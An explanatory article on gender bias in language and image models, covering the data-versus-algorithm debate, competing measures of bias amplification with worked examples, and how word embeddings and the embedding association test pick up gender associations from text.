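# Data Bias and Algorithmic Bias in Gendered Language Models: How Models Inherit and Amplify Skews in Their Training Data

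## What data bias and algorithmic bias mean

Gender bias in language models is a tendency of text-generating and translation systems to link some occupations, traits and activities with men and others with women. Part of it, called data bias, comes from the text used to train these systems. Another part, called algorithmic bias, can come from how a system learns from that text and generates output. The two are harder to tell apart than their names suggest.

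The Hungarian sentence "ő egy mérnök", for example, can mean either "he is an engineer" or "she is an engineer", because "ő" has no gender and nothing else in the sentence indicates one. An English translation with "he" or "she" therefore adds information, and researchers have used such sentences to test Google Translate. If the translation is nearly always "he", the reason could be that most engineers are men, that people write more about the male ones, or that the developers happened to collect more text about male engineers. The software might also always choose the more likely pronoun, even if it is only slightly more likely.

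### From the world to the output

These possibilities belong to one process, and the share of women among engineers, for example, can shift at every step. The process starts with the actual share in the world. People write about engineers, and developers gather some of that writing into a training set. A model learns word probabilities from the training set, and an output procedure turns those probabilities into a sentence.

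Bias can enter text data early, because how often texts describe a situation need not match how often it occurs, or how often people believe it occurs. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021), which covers 304 papers, calls this gap reporting bias. Developers then filter the text, for example with blocklists, which remove documents containing words that someone presumed to be toxic. According to *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, such lists have removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minority groups, including the language that LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health.

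A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, it takes in a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (The units are often pieces of words.) The training procedure then adjusts the values so that the word that actually follows would get a slightly higher probability next time.

Suppose a certain phrase about an engineer is followed by "she" 12 times out of 100 in the training text and by "he" the other 88. The usual training objective penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. If the model gives "she" a probability of p and "he" the rest, the average penalty is −0.12 log p − 0.88 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.12. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, training pushes the model towards the proportion in the text. But few phrases occur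 a hundred times, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and its probabilities can then differ from the proportion in the text.

Developers call a model at this stage a base model. Most commercial chatbots then go through post-training, which is further training on example answers, preferences between answers, or tasks with checkable results. Post-training can change the probabilities again.

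A language model turns its probabilities into words in a step called decoding. Greedy search takes the most probable word each time, and beam search looks for the most probable sequence of words. Sampling draws words at random according to their probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likelier ones. If "he" has a probability of 88% and "she" has 12%, greedy search writes "he" every time, while plain sampling writes "she" in about 12 sentences out of 100. Other machine learning systems have a similar step. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe a loan-approval model that outputs a score between 0 and 1, and its developers must decide what score counts as a "yes".

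Some languages require a choice of gender more often than English does. In a language with grammatical gender, nouns fall into classes, such as masculine and feminine in Spanish, and the words that go with them must agree. "Engineer" has to become "ingeniero" or "ingeniera" in Spanish even when the English doesn't state the person's gender. Writers often use the masculine form in such cases, a convention called the masculine default. A model that does the same may be following this grammatical convention as much as any association between men and engineering, and the two are hard to separate because both are in its training text.

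### Bias compared with what?

Data bias is a skew in the training data, which a model can reproduce without adding to it. Algorithmic bias is the part of a skew in the output that comes from the learning objective, model design, training procedure or output method rather than from the proportions in the data. Bias amplification is a skew in the output that is in the same direction as the skew in the training data, but larger. As Birhane notes, people also use "algorithmic bias" as a looser shorthand for trouble at any step, from framing a problem to releasing a product.

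All of this depends on the baseline against which one compares the output. Four baselines are common: an even split between women and men, employment figures, people's beliefs about who does a job, and the training data. The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. Suppose a system translates a thousand sentences about engineers whose gender the source doesn't specify, and writes "she" in 20% of them. The figures in this table are invented.

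| Baseline | Female share among engineers | An output of 20% is |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 30 points more male |
| Employment figures | 30% | 10 points more male |
| People's average guess | 25% | 5 points more male |
| Training data | 12% | 8 points less male |

An auditor who compared the output with employment figures would report that the system exaggerates the dominance of men in engineering, while a researcher who compared it with the training text would report that the system softened a skew. Both would be right, but only the comparison with the training text isolates the effect of the learning and output procedures. The training text was 12% female, 38 points below an even split, and the output was 20% female, so the procedures reduced the skew by 8 points. Had the output been 5% female, the procedures would have amplified the skew by 7 points.

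None of this settles which baseline the output should match. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate the question in an earlier version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. Women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and they ask whether an image search for "CEO" should also show 5% women. They leave the judgment to the people the results affect, and note that it may go against the data even when the data reflect the world perfectly. Google had by then changed its results to show more women.

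Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, define bias relative to an "ideal distribution" that the researcher specifies for the application. A model has what they call an outcome disparity when the distribution of its predictions, given a human attribute such as gender, differs from that ideal. The same model can therefore be biased in one use and not in another. They acknowledge that the ideal is awkward to specify, because the true distribution in a population may be unavailable, many people may not consider it ideal, and agreement on an alternative may be impossible. In that case, they suggest choosing only a direction of change, such as moving the pronouns for computer scientists towards an even split.

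The word "bias" can be confusing because its meaning varies by field. In statistics, a biased sample is one that misrepresents its population. In law or psychology, the word usually implies unjust treatment. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine?*, draws on earlier work by Whittlestone and colleagues to show that a data set can be unbiased in the statistical sense and still carry the prejudices of the society that produced it. For example, a perfectly representative sample of English text about engineers would still carry those prejudices.

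### How researchers have sorted the sources

The oldest classification still in wide use is from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 distinguished three kinds of bias in computer systems. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who build a system, and usually exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the design, such as a screen too small to show every option or a crude formalisation of a vague concept. Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or their society differ from what the designers expected.

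The kinds of bias overlap in practice. Stinson (2022), in the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, applies them to Street Bump, an app that used smartphones in moving cars to detect damaged roads. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so stood to get more repairs. This could be due to existing inequality, the app's reliance on a certain kind of phone, or a wrong assumption about its users, and Stinson finds it hard to say which.

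Suresh and Guttag offer a finer division, partly because they find the terms "data bias" and "algorithmic bias" too vague to be useful. Their seven sources follow the life of a system. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise while people produce the data:

- Historical bias exists even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the world itself has the skew. Their example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for the meanings of words, in which "nurse" is strongly associated with words for women and "engineer" with words for men.
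- Representation bias means that the data contain too little of some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China.
- Measurement bias means that a recorded label is a poor stand-in for what one wants to know.

The remaining four arise in building and using the model. Learning bias is the closest to algorithmic bias in the narrow sense. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies the framework to software that recognises speakers by their voices, describes learning bias as modelling choices that amplify disparities in performance. Aggregation bias comes from treating groups alike when they need separate treatment, and evaluation bias comes from unsuitable tests or metrics. Deployment bias arises when the model's actual use does not match the problem its designers had in mind.

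The labels matter because the remedies can differ even when both faults lie in the data. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses more cases in women, and improves its performance by adding records of female patients. The other builds a model to rate job applicants and finds that it gives women lower ratings. Adding more women to the data makes no difference, because the model learns from ratings people gave to earlier applicants, and the added ratings reflect the same prejudice.

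For language models, the most useful of these schemes may be the one by Shah and colleagues, because it treats amplification as a separate origin of bias. They list four origins. Labels can be wrong (label bias), the people in the data can differ from the people on whom the model will be used (selection bias), and ready-made word representations can carry stereotypes from text that the developer never sees (semantic bias). The fourth, overamplification, happens during learning, when the model relies on a small difference between groups, perhaps even an acceptable one, and makes it larger in its predictions. In one data set of image descriptions they cite, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention a woman, but standard models trained on it predicted a woman 63% of the time. Overamplification can happen even when the data were collected and labelled well and the programmer isn't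 prejudiced.

### Is bias a data problem?

The best-known argument over these distinctions began in June 2020, when a user gave a pixelated picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a system that produces sharp faces from blurry ones, and got back a white man. VentureBeat reported that the system also turned Muhammad Ali white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded on Twitter, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that the network had learned from mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, objected in a post recorded by Synced (2020), "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

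Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) had already quoted LeCun taking this position: "Bias in data can be fixed." The article described a divide between people who want to repair biased systems, among whom it placed LeCun, and people who want to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions altogether.

LeCun's position was also more careful than the one sentence suggests. *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), Andrey Kurenkov's article in The Gradient, collects the posts that followed. In them, LeCun denied having said that systems are biased *only* when data are, and named the features, the architecture, the objective function and the deployment as other causes. He argued that engineers' choices were a primary cause of bias when they designed features by hand, but that data is now the main source because modern networks learn their features from raw input. He added that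 choosing one standard architecture over another does not by itself make a system favour people of a certain type.

The best experimental support for this side comes from Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*. They had about 400 machine learning engineers each build a program to predict people's mathematical ability from biographical details, and examined 8.2 million of the predictions. Some engineers received data with realistic gaps in who was sampled, and others received data without the gaps. Two more groups received the flawed data with a reminder about bias, and one of them also got a short guide to correcting for it. The flawed data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers who were women or from minorities, or who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test, did not write less biased code. The reminder made the programs more accurate,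 but mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias.

That is strong evidence against blaming the programmers' prejudices. The experiment is less informative about algorithmic bias in the narrow sense, because it compared data with people and did not test whether a learning objective or an output rule enlarges a skew. It also studied the prediction of test scores, which is a rather different task from choosing pronouns.

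Several replies to LeCun addressed that gap. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in language processing, wrote that systems had repeatedly amplified slight biases in their data, and that a completely unbiased data set is practically impossible. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even with the whole American population as training data, the choice between two standard measures of error would change how many faces came out white. El Mhamdi did not support this with an experiment, but different error measures do have different optimal answers on the same data.

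Stinson illustrates the principle with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into a set number of clusters by minimising the total distance from the points to their cluster centres. Suppose the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, and the algorithm has to find two clusters. Both centres can end up inside the large group, because placing them there reduces the total distance most, and the small group is then treated as outliers. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective, and the revised algorithm gave each group its own cluster using the same data.

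LeCun also proposed equalising how often each category appears during training. Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this is "also an algorithmic choice", and doubted that data and algorithm can be easily separated. Suresh and Guttag similarly object that LeCun's remark treats data as "a static artifact", when people decide what to collect, how to sample it and how to label it. On this view, choosing the data is a design decision, so designers are still responsible for bias that comes from the data.

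The reply is correct about responsibility, but the distinction still holds. Stinson separates the question of where in a system a bias sits from the question of who is to blame for it, which the dispute had treated as one. Developers may well be at fault for using a skewed collection of text, but researchers can still keep the text fixed and change the learning or the decoding, or keep the procedure fixed and change the text, and observe the effect on the pronouns.

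Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, gives practical reasons to look at the model as well as the data. Hooker argues that repairing the data requires knowing in advance which sensitive attributes cause harm, and having complete labels for those attributes and any proxies for them. This is rarely feasible for large collections of text or images. Design choices are easier to change, and they also affect bias. For example, networks tend to learn rare and difficult examples late in training, so stopping early does the most harm to groups that are rare in the data. Hooker also warns that treating bias as purely a data problem lets model designers see it as somebody else's job. Hooker describes overall harm as a product of both the data and the model, and does not suggest neglecting the data.

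Most of Hooker's evidence concerns what Shah and colleagues call error disparity, where a model makes more mistakes for one group than for another. A translation system that writes "he" for every engineer has an outcome disparity, and proving one kind of disparity does not prove the other. Hooker shows that design can matter, but not how much it matters for gendered words.

Recent writing mostly accepts that data and design both contribute to bias. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, treat data-driven and design-driven bias as reinforcing each other. Birhane lists the idea that bias comes only from data among the field's "perpetual myths". Birhane also reports a more basic objection from Black feminist scholars and scholars of science and technology, who argue that the phrase "algorithmic bias" makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental technical fault,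 which removes responsibility from the people involved.

Arriagada-Bruneau goes furthest, arguing that the central mistake is to treat bias as a separate flaw somewhere in the pipeline, because this turns a question about institutions and power into one about engineering. On this account, bias is a lasting condition that institutions have to manage, and no correction to data or code will remove it. The argument is persuasive about remedies but less so about diagnosis. Part of the paper's evidence is a study by Degelin and colleagues of a system that recommends research grants. Bias against Black applicants persisted after the researchers had balanced the data, and grew when they included applicants' names in the later training. They could trace that growth to the names only because they had controlled what went into the data.

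## How amplification is measured

To tell whether a model has amplified a skew, researchers need to measure the skew in the training data and in the output the same way, and they need a rule for comparing the results. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first such measure for machine learning, and many later measures revise it. Its evidence came from software that labels photographs, not software that generates text. The difference matters because a label can usually be judged right or wrong, whereas a pronoun for an engineer of unstated gender cannot.

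### The original measure

For an activity or object *o* and a gender *g*, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of times that *o* and *g* occur together and the sum runs over all genders in the data. With two genders, the score of cooking for women is the number of cooking pictures with a woman divided by the number with a woman or a man. This is what a gender share is, and a score above one half counts as a skew towards that gender.

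Zhao and colleagues then take the gender that each activity favours in the training set, and subtract its training score b from its score b̂ in the model's predictions on new pictures. The average over all N activities is the mean amplification:

mean amplification = (1/N) Σ [b̂(o, g) − b(o, g)], for pairs with b(o, g) > 1/2

Their best-known example comes from imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with an activity and with who or what takes part in it. In the training pictures of cooking, the cook is a woman in about 66% of cases and a man in about 33%. In the model's predictions, the figures are 84% and 16%. The bias score therefore rose by 18 points.

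People more often quote this result as a rise from "33%" to "68%", which are the gaps between women and men: 66 − 33 in training and 84 − 16 in the predictions. The gap grows twice as fast as the score because men lose every point that women gain. Someone who mistook these figures for the share of women would think the model had turned a mostly male activity into a mostly female one.

Cooking was also an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the mean amplification was 0.050, or 5 points. It was 0.072 for activities where one gender appeared in more than 70% of the training pictures. Only 45.75% of activities showed any amplification, so some large increases must have pulled up the average. The male share for "serving", for example, fell from 40% to 12%.

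The second data set was COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Zhao and colleagues looked at 66 kinds of object and took the gender of the people from the captions. Mean amplification was 0.036 (a results table in the same paper has 0.032), and 65.67% of the kinds of object showed some amplification.

### Base rates and direction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reexamined the COCO predictions and found faults in the measure. One is that its threshold of one half ignores how common each gender is overall. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men appear in about 71% of all the pictures. They appear in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, which means that ovens are associated with women. The original measure treats ovens as a male object because 56% is above one half. When the model strengthened the association with women, the measure therefore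 recorded a *reduction* in bias of 0.10.

Text has the same imbalance. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that male pronouns are three times as common as female ones in the One Billion Word Benchmark, the training text of ELMo, an early language model. Male pronouns also appear more often alongside occupation words, even for stereotypically female occupations. If a quarter of all gendered pronouns are female, an occupation with 40% female pronouns leans female relative to the text as a whole, but the original measure would count it as male.

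The other main fault is that the measure merges two directions of influence. When a model labels pictures, the person's gender can affect its guess about the object, or the object can affect its guess about the gender. Keyboards, for example, were paired with men 70% of the time in the training data and 83% of the time in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but predicted "man" too often in pictures of keyboards (78% of the time, against a true figure of 70%). The problem was in how the model guessed gender, so changing how it detects keyboards would not have fixed it.

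Their replacement produces a separate score for each direction. For a gender *a* and a task *t* (an activity, object or occupation), the change Δ is

- from gender to task: P(model predicts t | a) − P(t | a)
- from task to gender: P(model predicts a | t) − P(a | t)

Δ keeps its sign if *a* and *t* occur together in the training data more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(a, t) > P(a)P(t). Otherwise its sign flips. The final score is the average over all pairs of gender and task, and it is positive when the model has strengthened the associations already in the data.

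The two measures can disagree completely. This table uses the counts from one of Wang and Russakovsky's examples, with cooking as the task.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 90 | 30 |
| Actually cooking | 30 (33%) | 20 (67%) |
| Predicted to be cooking | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) |

This model always recognises gender correctly, but it predicts that every woman is cooking and no man is. By any ordinary standard, it has made the stereotype stronger. Under the original measure, cooking counts as 60% male because 30 of the 50 people cooking are men. None of the predicted cooks are men, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which would indicate a large reduction in bias.

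Under the directional measure, men have a negative association with cooking because 33% of them cook, compared with 42% of everyone. Their predicted rate falls by 0.33, which counts as +0.33 because the measure flips the sign for negative associations. The women's rate rises by 0.33, which also counts as +0.33. The average is therefore +0.33, which indicates amplification. The score from task to gender is zero because the model made no mistakes about gender.

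Wang and Russakovsky also tested their measure on BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences about 32 occupations and scored the same outputs against several baselines. The score from occupation to pronoun was +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against counts from English Wikipedia (part of BERT's training text), and −0.125 against American employment figures, so the choice of baseline again reverses the finding. The Wikipedia result is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of 0.031 either way. The counts behind it are also rough because they can include sentences like "She went to see the doctor", where, as Wang and Russakovsky point out, "she" is not the doctor.

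### Shift, spread and errors

Much of the original COCO result arose because the model predicted "man" too often overall. It predicted a man in 75.6% of pictures, but only 71.2% had one. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off for predicting "man" so that the two rates matched, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own correction had reduced it only to 0.021. Predicting "man" too often had counted as amplification because 86.6% of the objects were skewed towards men in the training data, and any increase in predictions of "man" for those objects raises the score.

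A drift like this is a shift, in which every occupation or object moves towards the same gender. It differs from a wider spread, in which "male" occupations become more male and "female" ones more female. The invented figures below are the percentages of women in a training text and in two possible outputs.

| | Nurse | Lawyer | Engineer | Average | Gap between nurse and engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
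| Training text | 80 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 65 |
| Shifted output | 95 | 55 | 30 | 60 | 65 |
| Spread output | 90 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 85 |

In the shifted output, the share of women in each occupation is 15 points higher, but the gap between the occupations is unchanged. In the spread output, the average share is unchanged, but the gap is 20 points wider, so the occupations are more sharply divided by gender.

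A single average can hide this. On the original measure, the spread output scores about +7 points, as expected. The shifted output scores −5, because the move towards women increases the skew of one female-leaning occupation and reduces the skew of two male-leaning ones. A shift of 15 points towards men would score +5, although the gaps would again be the same. If equal numbers of occupations lean each way, a shift cancels out. Something similar happened with BERT, whose general preference for "he" strengthened the skew for some occupations and weakened it for others, so its effect roughly cancelled out in the average.

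Other studies use the word "amplification" for the shift itself. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model with its training text and defines amplification as the average change in the percentage of women. By that definition, the shifted output scores +15 and the spread output scores zero.

Reporting two numbers is clearer, one for the overall shift in gender share and one for the order of occupations, as Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) do in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. They asked ten language models, including GPT-4o, for story openings about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation from each model. To measure the shift, they averaged the difference between the male share in the stories and in American employment figures. The male share was 14 to 29 percentage points lower in the stories, depending on the model. To compare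 the order of occupations, they used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of occupations and subtracts the proportion ranked in opposite orders from the proportion ranked in the same order. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Compared with people's ratings of how male each job seems, the models scored between 0.46 and 0.74, so their ranking of jobs from most female to most male stayed fairly conventional even though the stories had many more women than the workforce does.

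Kendall's tau measures whether two rankings agree, not how far apart the values are. An output with 60% women among nurses, 50% among lawyers and 45% among engineers has a perfect tau because its order matches the training text in the table, even though the gap between nurses and engineers has shrunk from 65 points to 15. Chen and colleagues also had no training text to compare with, so their figures cannot show whether the models amplified anything.

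If a text introduces "Mr Lee, a nurse" and the model continues with "she", the model has made a countable error. When software labels pictures, every prediction is either right or wrong, and a model with perfect accuracy has zero amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies the automated scoring of work by English language learners, defines amplification as the gap between two groups of students in the model's high scores, minus the same gap in the human-labelled data. The predicted rate for a group exceeds the true rate by the proportion of false positives minus the proportion of false negatives, so amplification can be broken down entirely into errors.

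That breakdown is impossible when the text doesn't state a gender. No single "he" after "the engineer" is wrong, and the skew exists only in the proportions over many sentences. A language model can therefore handle every stated gender correctly and still amplify a skew considerably.

### Comparing like with like

Even a good measure will give misleading results if the training examples and the test prompts describe different situations. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this problem with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts, and LAION, the public collection of captioned web images it was trained on. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the percentage of women in these pictures with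 the percentage in training pictures whose captions named the occupation. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training pictures.

But the captions differed considerably from the prompts. Nearly 60% of the captions stated a gender, and people do this more often when the gender is unexpected. The captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

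Measured amplification depends on which training pictures are compared with the generated ones. Women were 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures and 25% of those in all the training pictures, a gap that would suggest strong amplification. But women were 40% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions stated a gender and 10% in those whose captions did not. The prompts stated no gender, so the relevant training figure is 10%, which the model reproduced without amplifying the skew.

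Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations with captions that were progressively more like the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompts in wording | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 |

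They also used the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of that drop is automatic, because a prompt that mentions a "female mechanic" already specifies the gender, and the pictures matched the stated gender 98.41% of the time. Captions without gender words give a more informative figure of 2.05 points, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

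Most of the apparent amplification came from the comparison, though probably not all of it. The calculation also leaves out occupations whose skew changed direction, so a job that went from mostly women to mostly men would not appear in the average. Someone who types a short prompt does get pictures that are more skewed than the training collection, as the 12.57-point figure indicates, but the figure cannot show that the learning procedure added the skew. Small changes in wording also have large effects. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

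The same problem affects language models. A count of gendered words near "engineer" includes phrases like "the first female engineer" and sentences in which "she" is the engineer's client. A prompt such as "The engineer said that" resembles neither. A better comparison would use training sentences that, like the prompt, don't indicate the engineer's gender before a pronoun refers to the engineer.

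*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a related risk in labelling studies. If the test pictures contain a different mix of people and activities from the training pictures, the difference can be mistaken for bias in the model.

### Newer measures

Several recent measures use prediction instead of counting. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) gives the example of a data set in which exactly half of the cooking pictures show women, but most of those women wear hairnets and the men do not. If no label records the hairnets, gender and cooking look balanced, and both the original measure and Wang and Russakovsky's give zero amplification whatever the model does. Yet the model can learn to associate hairnets with women and predict "woman" too often when a picture contains one.

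Tokas and colleagues instead train a small separate classifier to guess the activity from the gender, once with the true activity labels and once with the labels that the model predicted. If Ψ is the quality of the guesses, the score is

(Ψ for the model − Ψ for the data) / (Ψ for the model + Ψ for the data)

The new score always lies between −1 and 1, and swapping the roles of gender and activity gives the score for the other direction. Researchers tested it on COCO pictures with equal numbers of men and women for every object, gradually covering up the people so that the model had to guess gender from the background. The two older measures stayed at zero, while the new score rose from 0.023 to 0.104.

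However, the new measure defines unbiased data differently. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer hires a quarter of each group. Wang and Russakovsky's measure treats these data as unbiased because the hiring rates are equal, while the predictive measure treats them as biased because the numbers of men and women differ. Tokas and colleagues recommend the older measure in such cases. Their own measure also produces only an overall score, so an increase for cooking can cancel out a decrease for gardening.

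*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) presents a measure for image captions, the closest of these measures to text generation. Counting pairs of words treats "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball" as the same. The paper's method instead hides the gendered words in a caption and trains a classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest. If the classifier does better on the model's captions than on human-written ones, after some adjustment for how common each object is, the model has amplified a skew.

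In one test, Nair and colleagues chose human-written captions in which men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs, such as "lay" for men and "sit" for women. As they made the verbs more uneven, from a 30–20 split to a 45–5 split, their bias score rose from 0.64 to 0.89. The measures based only on gender and object stayed at 0.50, meaning no bias. Nair and colleagues also studied 13 captioning models. Three had not been trained on these captions, so the researchers describe those models' scores as differences from human captions, not as amplification.

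All of these scores can be noisy. Wang and Russakovsky found that retraining the same model from a different random starting point barely changes its accuracy but can change its amplification a lot, so they recommend reporting a margin of error over several runs. Of 48 fairness papers they checked from leading conferences, 25 reported results without one. Scores for rare combinations are even noisier, because a few pictures can change them a lot. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* proposes leaving out combinations with fewer than a minimum number of training examples.

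The terminology is not settled either. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares the probabilities that a medical language model gives to words for different groups of patients with how often those words appear in clinical notes about the same groups. It classifies a result as amplification when the difference between groups in the model's probabilities runs in the opposite direction from the difference in the notes. In the older sense, that would be a reversal. The paper's definition also excludes cases where the model doubles a skew in the same direction.

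Another approach is to measure how well the training data predict the model's bias. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people pictured in a LAION collection. A straight-line fit based on how often each gender occurs with certain words in the captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. This is good evidence that the models' skews follow the data, but it does not rule out amplification. In the example of the nurse, lawyer and engineer, the training percentages predict both outputs almost perfectly, but the line has a slope of 1 for the shifted output and about 1.3 for the spread one.

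## How models inherit gender skews from text

A language model learns about engineers and nurses from what people have written about them. Its gender associations depend on how that writing differs from the world and on how training turns patterns in the writing into numbers.

### How text comes to differ from the world

Men write much of the text online. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites studies from 2011 and 2013 in which Wikipedia editors and Reddit users were disproportionately male. Developers often train models on text from both sites. Stańczak and Augenstein note that the available texts also mainly discuss and quote men, because women are underrepresented in most areas of society. For example, the collections used to train translation systems contain at least 2.6 times as many masculine-specific sentences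 as feminine-specific ones.

Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume. They may write "politician" for a man but "female politician" for a woman, which treats men as the norm. This habit raises the share of women among people whose gender the text states. Suppose 10 of 100 mechanics are women, and writers state the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men, as in the image captions that Seshadri and colleagues studied. The captions would then state the gender of about 7 women and 27 men, so women would be 20% of the mechanics with a stated gender, twice their actual share.

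Text can therefore be more or less male than the world, depending on which tendency is stronger. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) measured the skew in a Google News collection of more than 100 billion words. They used word embeddings to score 2,986 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from −1 (most female) to 1 (most male). About 56% of the categories leaned male. But across the 685 occupations they could match with American employment figures for 2019, the average score was 0 in the news text and 0.08, or slightly male, in the workforce. Google's image results were more male than either, at 0.15. One likely reason is that a sentence such as "The doctor administered the test" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, while a photograph usually does.

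The researchers scaled these text scores from −1 for the most female category to 1 for the most male, so a score of 0 does not mean that half the mentions are of women. The result held when they rescaled the scores in other ways, but it is weaker evidence than a count of women and men in the text would be.

### From co-occurrence to association

Counting is the simplest way to find associations in text. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 books from 34 countries, counted the sentences that contain an occupation and either male or female words, but not both. As with the Wikipedia counts for BERT, the gendered word may refer to someone other than the person with the job.

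Word embeddings come from prediction instead. In one common method, which *Speciesism in everyday language* explains with a sentence about a knife, training goes roughly as follows:

1. Every word starts with its own list of random numbers, often about 300 of them.
2. The training procedure removes a word from a stretch of text, such as "knife" from "please put the knife on the table", and combines the numbers of the surrounding words.
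3. The model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The better a word's numbers match the combined numbers, the higher its probability.
4. The procedure adjusts the numbers so that "knife" would get a higher probability next time, and moves on to another gap.

If the missing word is "nurse" and the words around it often include "she" or "her", these adjustments gradually make the numbers for "nurse" better match contexts with female words. The procedure doesn't identify whom "she" refers to, so sentences about a nurse's female patients have the same effect.

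Two words can become associated in an embedding without ever appearing together in the text. If "nurse" and "midwife" both occur near "ward" and "patient", they end up with similar vectors, and "nurse" can pick up some of the association between "midwife" and women. This is useful for rare words, but it means an embedding's associations may not match how often the words appear together.

Researchers treat each list of numbers as a direction in space, called a vector, and usually measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Differences between vectors can also carry meaning. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", researchers look for a word whose vector differs from that of "woman" in about the same way as the vector for "computer programmer"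 differs from that of "man". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, got the answer "homemaker" from an embedding trained on Google News.

Words other than occupations also carry gender associations. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, the sentence "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" and compared its probabilities for "him" and "her", with "her" getting 53%. When they replaced "the chef" with "someone", "her" rose to 65%, which suggests that "chef" had shifted the prediction towards "him" in a sentence that otherwise favoured "her". Sabir and Sharma conclude that object nouns generally lean female and verbs lean male, but the direction of their result for verbs depended on which of five embeddings they used.

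### The association test

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the standard test for these associations in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, published in revised form in *Science* in 2017. They adapted the test from psychology's Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into paired categories. People tend to sort faster when they associate the paired categories with each other, such as flowers with pleasant words.

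The version for embeddings uses cosines in place of sorting times. For a word *w* and two sets of words *A* and *B*, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where *a* runs over the words in *A* and *b* over those in *B*. If *A* contains career words and *B* contains family words, a positive score means that *w* is closer to careers. The test then compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as male and female names:

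effect size = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / SD of s over all words in X and Y

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the test divides the names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger.

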